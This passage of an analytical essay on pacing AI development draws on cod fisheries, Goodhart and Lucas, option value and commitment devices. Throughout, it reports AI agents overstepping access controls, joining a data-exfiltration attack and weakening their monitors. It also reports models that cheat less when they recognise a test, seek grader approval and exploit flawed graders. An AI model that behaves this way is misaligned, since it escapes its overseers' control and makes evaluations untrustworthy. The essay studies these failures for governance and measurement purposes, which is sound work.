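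The breach is one of 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Most date from May or June, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company found or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of data on hospital beds, and an automated grader marked some of its answers correct. If such grades feed back into training, the process meant to correct the agent's behavior reinforces it instead.

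In September, OpenAI committed to regular disclosure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) called this a step in the right direction but pointed out that the process is internal and voluntary. Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026), although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

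OpenAI's own cases of AI misbehavior led it to doubt that the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

### Do the lessons carry over?

Correcting one model helps with later ones only if the lesson carries over, and the evidence is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories of AIs behaving well. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score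 but not the results of separate audits.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing for the Anthropic team that studies how its models work internally. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both can be right if the result depends on what the training teaches. In Kutasov's experiments, the methods that generalized taught the model principles or showed it examples of them being applied, whereas practice on the test taught it little beyond the test. A developer who patches each failure as it appears may be doing something closer to practice on the test. OpenAI does report that improving its long-running model on tests built from that model's failures made it safer in real use, but it gives no figures.

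These results concern new situations, but a more capable model is a different kind of change because it can do things its predecessor couldn't. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's earlier models would have concluded that blocking a model's access was enough to stop it, but blocking access didn't stop the persistent model. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

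The models of 2023 could hardly deceive or cheat, and Amodei thought they were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these failures directly. But future models may have some important trait that current ones lack.

### The first attempt that has to succeed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that trial and correction will fail for AI systems strong enough to overpower people. Developers cannot specify a system's aims in detail when they train it, so it may acquire aims that fit its training but lead it to act in unintended ways in new circumstances. People can find such faults and try again while the system is weak, but in their view a serious fault in a strong enough system would kill everyone.

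Developers can experiment freely before that point, but the result has to hold afterward, when the system has options it never had during the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. Probes still fail, even though engineers understand them far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argues that researchers can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. For example, they can produce deception or cheating in weaker systems and test which remedies work. He also expects AI to greatly advance research before any system could defeat humanity with some exotic technology,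 so people would know more by then than they do today. He concedes that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build more powerful systems.

Another reply is that the danger point can move. A system that could overpower today's society might fail against one with well-defended computers and AI overseers. The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt the overseers. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, even though their recorded reasoning showed they recognized it as unethical. OpenAI also found that some agents refused to take part and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but they didn't stop the attack.

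Both sides accept that some failures would be final. They disagree about whether the behaviour of systems that can't overpower people is good evidence about systems that can. Suppose an alignment method is equally likely to be sound or to work only while the system is weak. If weak systems would behave well in either case, five well-behaved generations of models leave those probabilities unchanged, just as the manager learned nothing about the lake from light fishing. But if a sound method has a 10% chance of a visible failure in each generation and an unsound one has a 30% chance, five generations without a failure raise the probability that the method is sound from 50% to 78%.

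Gradualists expect evidence of the second kind. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most dangerous faults to stay hidden, partly because a capable system with the wrong aims would have a reason to behave well until it could win. The incidents of 2026 support the gradualists in one respect, since serious faults showed up early, at a scale that everyone survived. Even so, a weight of 78% leaves a 22% chance that the method will fail when the system becomes strong, which might be acceptable when setting rules for a hunting season but not when nobody can correct the error.

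### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government can dam a valley now or wait one period. The dam is worth 7 in each period and can never be removed. The untouched valley is worth 6 in the first period and either 2 or 10 in the second, with equal probability. The government will learn which before it chooses again.

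Damming now gives 7 + 7 = 14. Leaving the valley alone in both periods gives 12 on average, so the dam looks better. But a government that waits can build the dam if the valley turns out to be worth 2 and keep the valley if it is worth 10. The second period is then worth 8.5 on average, for a total of 14.5. Writing $D$ for the dam's value in the second period and $V$ for the valley's, the gain from being able to decide later is

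$$E[\max(D,V)] - \max(D, E[V]) = 8.5 - 7 = 1.5$$

This is the option value. It exceeds the 1 that the government gives up in the first period by waiting, so waiting is worthwhile even for a government that doesn't mind risk. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, the option value would be zero and it should build the dam at once.

Publishing a model's weights resembles building the dam. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't take back weights that other people have copied. Something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI's persistent model posted results in public. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it.

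Suppose releasing a model's weights brings 2 units more benefit a year than offering access through the developer's servers. If the model proves dangerous, the released weights cause 30 units of harm in the second year. Suppose also that a year of use on the developer's servers would reveal any danger without causing comparable harm.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Wait a year, then decide |
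|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 20% | −2.0 | 1.6 |

At 10%, publishing now does more good than harm on average, but waiting is better. At 5%, the danger is too unlikely to justify losing a year of benefits. The answer also depends on how much the developer learns from the year of use. If it revealed a danger only half the time, waiting would be worth 0.4 in the 10% case, and publishing now would again be better.

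Ordinary use might well not reveal the danger, because people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. OpenAI accepts that, before sharing a model's weights, a developer should consider how malicious users could modify it. The developer could make such modifications itself during the year, which would raise the value of waiting. But if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, one developer's restraint prevents little of the harm. In August OpenAI expected that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face incident.

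The government in Arrow and Fisher's example learns about the valley by waiting, whereas the argument for iterative deployment is that developers learn by releasing models. If publishing the weights were the only way to learn, holding them back would have no option value. But access through the developer's servers supplies much of the same information, and the developer can still decide later whether to publish the weights. The argument for learning by release therefore mostly supports the stages before the weights become public.

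### One world and no control group

Developers can copy a model and run the same task thousands of times while changing one condition, which is how OpenAI found the hundredfold difference between its evaluation setup and ChatGPT's. Mallard managers could never run such experiments. Nobody can copy society to test AI's effects on it either, so if unemployment rises as AI spreads, nobody can observe how much it would have risen without AI.

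Comparing models from different companies can fill a little of the gap. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. The comparison shows that better behaviour is achievable, but the models differ in too many ways for it to show which difference in training produced that behaviour.

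Comparing companies by their number of published incidents is riskier. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The collection depends on what the companies chose to describe, so a company that publishes more looks worse.

Countries that adopt different rules can also serve as comparisons. Suppose one country requires companies to report AI incidents, and the average reporting delay there falls from 80 days to 30. If the delay falls from 80 days to 60 in similar countries without the rule, the rule probably accounts for about 30 days of the 50-day drop. Australia may provide a real case, since its government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

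This method works only if a rule's effects stay mostly within the country that adopts it. A company that builds a faster reporting system for Australia may use it everywhere, which would make the Australian rule look less effective than it was. Harm also crosses borders. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and people anywhere can download a model with public weights.

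## When the measure misleads or the system reacts to it

On 2 July 1992, the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador after almost five centuries of fishing. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. In the 1980s, government scientists had estimated the size of the stock from both research surveys and catch rates, meaning how much fish trawlers caught per hour. Catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank. *Hyperaggregation of Fish and Fisheries* (Rose and Kulka, 1999) found that they even rose as the collapse approached, because the remaining cod crowded into a smaller area and the boats followed them.

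Suppose a million tonnes of cod are spread evenly over 100 fishing grounds, with 10,000 tonnes on each. If the stock falls to 200,000 tonnes and the survivors gather evenly on 20 grounds, each of those grounds still holds 10,000 tonnes. A skipper with sonar goes straight to one of them and catches as much per hour as before. A research ship that trawls randomly chosen grounds finds cod on only a fifth of them, so its average catch falls by 80%.

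Catch rates usually fall somewhat, but less than the stock. Fisheries scientists often treat them as proportional to $N^{\beta}$, where $N$ is the size of the stock. If $\beta$ is 1, the catch rate follows the stock exactly. Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001) compared 297 series of catch rates with research surveys in *Is Catch-per-Unit-Effort Proportional to Abundance?* and found that values below 1 were common. If an agency overlooks this and sets a quota of 20% of the stock it infers from catch rates, the share it really removes is

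$$\frac{\text{quota}}{N} = 0.2\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{\beta-1}$$

where $N_0$ is the original stock. With $\beta = 0.3$, an 80% decline lowers the catch rate by only 38%. The agency believes that 617,000 tonnes remain and allows boats to take 123,000, which is 62% of the fish that exist. When the stock is down to a tenth of its original size, the quota equals the whole stock. The feedback that should protect the cod takes a growing share of them as they become scarcer.

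Canada aimed to take roughly a fifth of the stock each year but took far more. Catch rates were only part of the reason. The surveys were noisy, and an unusually high result in 1986 supported the optimists. In 1989 the scientists cut their estimate sharply. Under the original target, the quota would then have been 125,000 tonnes, but the government, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000. Unusually cold water may have hurt the cod as well. The moratorium lasted until 2024.

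The catch rates became a worse proxy for what mattered as the fish and the boats moved, though nobody had falsified them. A measure can also fail because people change their behavior once it has consequences for them, or because the system behaves differently when it is measured. Recalibrating may fix a proxy that has drifted. It helps less when people will respond to the new measure too, or when the system reacts to measurement, because it may then behave perfectly during the calibration.

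### Goodhart and Lucas

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, concluded in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Economists had estimated how much money the British would hold at given incomes and interest rates. When the Bank relied on this work in the early 1970s, the money supply grew much faster than the estimates implied.

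Another example is the corset, a scheme the Bank used on and off between 1973 and 1980 to penalize banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing bills that their customers could sell directly to investors. The customers still got their loans, but the loans no longer showed up in the deposits the Bank counted. When the Bank dropped the scheme, the measured money supply jumped.

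In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas showed that such a relation can break down even if nobody tries to get round it. Suppose inflation varies by chance around 2%, and each extra point comes with half a point of extra output, because firms mistake higher prices for higher demand. A government that sees this in the data might raise inflation to 6% permanently, hoping for two points of extra output. Once firms expect 6%, they no longer make the mistake, and the extra output disappears. The relation in the data held only while firms expected inflation of about 2%, and the new policy changed that expectation.

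### A speed limit based on perplexity

If AI companies are to slow down so that safeguards can catch up, they need a measure of how fast they are going. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

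$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Developers call $L$ the pretraining loss when they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that scores well more likely.

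KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured the loss on some of its own source code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki reports that, despite this seemingly modest rise, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another once OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Tests of particular skills soon become too easy, whereas perplexity has remained the same measure for years.

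He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of a milestone, a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed their own version on 30 November. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, each to be passed only with adequate safeguards, and they suggest perplexity as the measure. Their version requires more of the measure than Pachocki's does. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* that even small models were already better than people at predicting text. So perplexity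 alone can't show how far a model exceeds people at anything else.

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Even a perfect model could not predict all of a text, so the loss has a floor above zero, and the size of an improvement depends on where that floor is. If the floor is 0.30, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes 5% of the avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.65, the same fall removes 40%.

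### Three drawbacks

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports sharing loss figures but sees three drawbacks in using them as a limit. The first is that the figures leave out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

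| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A speed limit needs an upper bound on capabilities, and Kaplan's explanation for the mismatch is that loss tends to set only a lower bound.

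The measure's history resembles that of the cod catch rates. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while capabilities rose a great deal. The loss has since begun to fall quickly again, so it isn't useless, but anyone who relied on it in 2024 would have thought progress had stalled.

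Computing power, an older proxy, has drifted in a similar way. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such rules assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Anthropic reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

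The second drawback is that developers can change the number by changing how they train and test their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler tricks. Some cases would also be unclear, such as a company starting to train its models to predict several tokens at once.

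Differences in how developers split text into tokens can distort the comparison even when nobody is trying to game it. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 30. If one developer's software divides the passage into 30 tokens, the loss per token is 1.0, but with 40 tokens it is 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so under an unadjusted limit its models would count as more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead solves this problem, and Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives.

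Perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence. On a series of yes-or-no questions, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 is never wrong and has a perplexity of 1.67. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth. It gets one in ten wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.27. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that choosing the model with the lower perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate one.

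The third drawback Kaplan lists is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to gain capability. The corset had a similar effect on lending. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep finding better pretraining methods that the limit stops them from using. If a company later broke the limit, or thieves passed the methods to a rival, progress could catch up very fast. The removal of the corset is a warning of this risk. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because it would give people more time and because companies could extend a shared standard once they had one.

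### How much would a cap slow progress?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would not prevent. He measured the perplexity of the base model for each of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's perplexity.

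At the same perplexity, later models scored 6.9 points higher per year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Capability at fixed perplexity therefore rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The choice of text hardly affected the result, which partly addresses a complaint that OpenAI measured its own models only on code.

If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. If growth in METR's time horizon slowed in the same proportion, the horizon would grow about sixfold instead of 32-fold during the 18-month delay considered earlier, or between 3- and 13-fold across Ivanov's interval. Slowing progress that much would be a large gain for a single rule, though AI would still advance quickly.

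Ivanov doubts that the number will transfer, and Lucas's argument explains much of why it might not. The 19 models come from developers who were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move researchers and computing power into reinforcement learning, and capability at fixed perplexity might rise faster than 6.9 points a year. It could also rise more slowly if reinforcement learning exhausts what it can draw from an unchanged base model. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Developers of open models can also train them on the answers of stronger closed models, an option that companies at the frontier lack.

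Nobody knows whether ten points near the top of a capability index add as much danger as ten points lower down, so halving the number of points gained each year might reduce the risk by much more or much less than half.

### Models that recognize tests

Perplexity can mislead even if the model is passive. Tests of behaviour have an extra problem, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, had models judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study.

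A model's ability to recognize a test is a problem only if the model behaves differently in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports signs that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 does. In a task that invited cheating, the model took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

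This was a few days' work on a single task, and the line might have acted as a reminder to behave well. But Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across peralice's whole collection of such traps, yet it later exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task. Some of its apparent honesty may therefore come from recognizing traps.

Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it recognises a test. A second AI model judges whether the readings connect an awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such a connection in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it prevented all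 misconduct in those transcripts and had no effect in the others, the true rate of misconduct would be about 1.75 times the measured rate.

Training can make this problem worse. A grader normally rewards what the developers want, so a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that follows its developers' intent. To separate the two motives, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They taught each version that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader favored.

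The result shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, but not how strong it is in released models, because the run included no safety training. A model with this motive would behave well wherever it expected a grader to reward good behaviour, so its test results would be little guide to how it acts elsewhere. The result also adds to Kaplan's worry about a cap that shifts effort into reinforcement learning.

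### Why more tests don't remove the error

METR's measurements of recent models have two kinds of error. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. An earlier METR note shows why. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The model could already do most of the tasks, and METR had too few long ones to find its limit. More long tasks would narrow the interval.

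They might not fix the other error, that benchmarks can overstate how well models do at real work. Companies train their models on tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's tests consist mostly of such tasks, so adding more of them would leave that bias in place.

Each test result $y_i$ can be written as

$$y_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\theta$ is the true value, $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise and $b$ is an error that all the tests share. The average of $n$ independent results has a noise of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise of one result. With enough tests the noise almost vanishes, but $b$ stays exactly as large as it was.

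Suppose Fable 5.2 would cheat on 34% of real tasks of some kind, but on only 7% of tasks of the same kind that it recognizes as tests. A developer who runs 100 recognizable tests would typically find a cheating rate of 7%, give or take 2.6 percentage points. With 10,000 tests, the margin would shrink to 0.26 points. The extra 9,900 tests would make the developer more confident in the estimate without bringing it any closer to 34%.

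Ordinary sensors have biases too. A thermometer may always read two degrees high, for example, and engineers correct this by comparing it with a better one. The bias in AI tests may change with every model, because a more capable model recognizes more tests. Correcting the model's behavior can also increase the bias. If a developer penalizes every misdeed found in tests, the model may learn to behave better, or only to recognize tests better, and the test results would improve in both cases.

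### Better ways to measure

Measures that fail for different reasons can expose one another's errors. Inshore fishers in Newfoundland, whose fixed nets and traps couldn't follow the cod as trawlers did, complained of falling catches for years before the collapse. Kaplan wants to supplement loss with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures on AI's share of the company's research, its oversight of agents and its allocation of computing power. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) considers the first two at least as important as the usual performance scores.

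Companies would need to agree in advance on what to do when the measures conflict. In the cod example, a perfect survey would show 200,000 tonnes, while the catch rates would imply 617,000. An agency that averaged the two would set a quota of 82,000 tonnes and still take 41% of the stock. Acting on the more alarming measure would have protected the cod, but with noisy measures it would also produce false alarms. For AI, a limit that applied as soon as either the loss or the capability score crossed a threshold would have covered o3, and companies could no longer avoid the limit by moving effort into reinforcement learning.

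Pretraining loss belongs in such a set partly because it would probably be hard for a model to fake. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning trains the model to satisfy a grader. A company could still manipulate the number, which is the failure critics of the proposal have in mind, so the measure is most useful against faking by the model.

Looking inside the model can help to estimate the bias. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal patterns that accompany Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, and the model misbehaved more in some tests. The size of this increase is a rough estimate of $b$. It may be too low if the researchers missed some of the patterns, and too high if suppressing them disturbed the model in other ways. Readings of these patterns are also only another proxy. If developers trained a model until the readings looked good, it might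 keep the behaviour but lose the pattern that reveals it.

Outside checks mainly guard against companies that choose flattering measures. METR had extensive access when it studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

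A model can recognize an outside evaluator's test as easily as its developer's. Outside evaluators therefore learn more from records of real work, where there is no test to recognize. Those records have to be complete, but AI agents have sometimes weakened the systems that monitor them.

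## Commitment devices: binding later choices now

In 1989 the Canadian government allowed a cod quota almost twice as large as its own target implied. A better survey would not have prevented this, because the government knew what it had planned to do and did not follow the plan.

Commitment devices address two different problems. One is that the planner may not want to carry out the plan when the time comes, as in this case. The other is that a rival may give way only after seeing that the planner has given up an option.

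### Plans that a later self won't keep

Economists often describe weak self-control with a single number, $\beta$. A person with present bias multiplies all future costs and benefits by $\beta$, which is less than 1, but counts today's in full. Plans for next week are sensible because $\beta$ reduces all their costs and benefits equally. When next week arrives, the immediate costs count in full while later benefits are still discounted, so the person may abandon the plan.

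Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, estimated $\beta$ for 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. The average was 0.55, and members valued the later benefit of a visit at $9.66. Suppose a visit on Friday takes $9 worth of effort. On Monday the visit looks worthwhile because the benefit exceeds the effort by 66 cents. On Friday the effort still counts as $9, but the benefit counts as only 0.55 × $9.66 = $5.31, so the member stays at home. An immediate $4 fine for staying at home would be enough to make the member go, so the member would never have to pay it.

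However, the members overestimated their self-control. On average they expected to behave as if $\beta$ were 0.84. A member with that belief predicts on Monday that the benefit will feel like $8.11 on Friday, and so agrees to a fine of $1. On Friday the benefit feels like only $5.31. Even with the $1 fine added, that is less than $9, so the member skips the gym and pays the fine. Someone who was completely unaware of the problem would not have agreed to the fine, and so would have been $1 better off.

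### Time inconsistency in governments

A government can have the same problem without any bias. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that doing what is best at each moment can lead to a bad result, even when policymakers know exactly how their policies work and share one fixed objective with the public. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even among identical households, so it doesn't require a conflict of interest like the one between a greedy despot and the people.

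One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built. Suppose living there is worth 20 to the homeowners, a flood would cause 50 in damage, and a levee costs 30. If the government could convince people it would never build the levee, nobody would move in. But once the houses are there, spending 30 to prevent 50 in damage is the right decision. People expect this, so they build, and society spends 30 for a benefit of 20. A law against building on the plain prevents the loss.

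Their main example is inflation. Unemployment $u$ falls below its natural rate $u^*$ only when inflation $x$ is higher than people expected, $x^e$:

$$u = u^* - \lambda\,(x - x^e)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the government tries to minimize $x^2 + 8u$. Whatever people expect, each extra point of inflation lowers $8u$ by 4, so the government raises inflation to 2%, beyond which $x^2$ would rise faster than $8u$ falls. If people expected no inflation, this surprise would lower the total by 4. But people know what the government is minimizing, so they expect 2%. Unemployment stays at its natural rate, and the total is 4 higher than if the government had been unable to raise inflation at all. Lucas had shown that such a policy stops working once people expect it. Kydland and Prescott argued that even a government that understands this ends up with the inflation.

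Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory cannot be applied to economic planning when people anticipate policy. People act today on what they think a government will do next year, whereas a room's temperature today doesn't depend on whether the thermostat will switch the heating on tomorrow. The conclusion holds even if people's forecasts are inaccurate, as long as they partly understand how policy responds to events.

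Kydland and Prescott's argument rules out choosing the best action afresh each time, but it still allows feedback. They recommend that a government compare several feedback rules, choose one that works well and bind itself to it. They also looked at governments that don't understand the economy and keep re-estimating how it works as people adapt to each new policy. In most of their examples, this process settled on a policy that was worse than a good rule. In some, it never settled, and the attempts to stabilize the economy made it less stable.

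### Convincing a rival

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how giving up an option can be an advantage. In an example similar to one in the book, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $10,000 to anyone else. Haggling would probably end at about $15,000. But the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he owes $9,000 if he pays more than $12,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. The seller accepts $12,000 because anyone else would pay only $10,000.

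The buyer gains because the seller knows about the bet, not because the bet helps his self-control. A fine for skipping the gym, by contrast, works just as well if nobody else hears of it. The buyer must also bet first. If the seller has already made a matching bet and will owe $9,000 for selling below $18,000, no price suits both of them, and together they lose the $10,000 that a sale would have been worth.

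The risk that both sides commit and the sale fails may not stop them from committing. Committing raises a bargainer's gain from $5,000 to $8,000 if the other side hasn't committed, but lowers it from $2,000 to nothing if the other side has. When neither can see what the other has done, committing is therefore worthwhile if the other is less than 60% likely to have committed. If each commits with a probability of 60%, the sale fails 36% of the time and each gains $3,200 on average, compared with $5,000 if neither could commit.

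### What happened when people could bind themselves

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) tested a savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw anything until they reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only attraction. A second group received a visit that encouraged them to save in ordinary accounts, and a control group received nothing.

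In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman worked with the same bank to offer smokers a harsher contract. They paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. The average balance reached 553 pesos, about $11 or a fifth of a month's income.

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) describes a third Philippine experiment, in which people agreed to make regular deposits towards an expense such as school fees and chose their own penalty for failing. According to a blog post that John wrote under the name Anett Hofmann, anyone who fell three deposits behind lost the account and paid the penalty.

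| | Locked savings | Deposits against smoking | Savings by instalment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, among those who received the offer | 28% | 11% | 27% |
| Average effect of the offer | 411 pesos more in the bank after a year | 3.4 to 5.7 points more people passed a surprise test after a year | 429 pesos more in the bank by the goal date |
| Signers who did not follow through | 50% made no deposit after the first | 66% failed the test at six months | 55% defaulted |

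In the first experiment, the offer raised savings by about 80%. Some of the clients clearly liked the lock, since 109 of the 110 whose dates arrived within the year left their money in. It is less certain that the lock raised savings more than encouragement would have. Clients offered the lock increased their savings by an average of 288 pesos more than those who only received a visit, a difference that could be due to chance. But compared with the visit alone, the offer did make clients 6.4 percentage points more likely to raise their savings by over a fifth.

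Signing the contract can explain only part of the smoking result. In the largest wave of the study, 515 people received the offer and about 59 of them passed the surprise test, roughly 15 more than the control group's rate would imply. Only nine of the 59 had signed the contract, so even if all nine quit because of it, about six of the additional quitters remain unexplained. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible, and chance could also explain part of the gap. The deposit may not be the only thing that helped the signers, because collectors also visited most of them every week. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much the deposit and the visits each contributed.

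John's results fit the gym member who agreed to a $1 fine. Most people who defaulted had chosen penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage, and more than half of the defaults came right after the account opened. Most clients either completed the plan or stopped at once. If unexpected expenses had been the main cause, more people would have dropped out along the way. People more aware of their own inconsistency signed less often, chose higher penalties and defaulted less. In the other studies John reviewed, too, often well under half of the signers followed through. In one exception, the researchers set high stakes and the participants set cautious targets.

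Defaulting doesn't prove that the contract did harm, since some smokers who failed the test reported spending less on cigarettes. Signing doesn't prove that a contract helps either, as Carrera and colleagues showed by offering gym members a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Someone without a self-control problem has no reason to take the conditional $80, yet 49% did, and those who received it went 3.5 times more than they otherwise would have.

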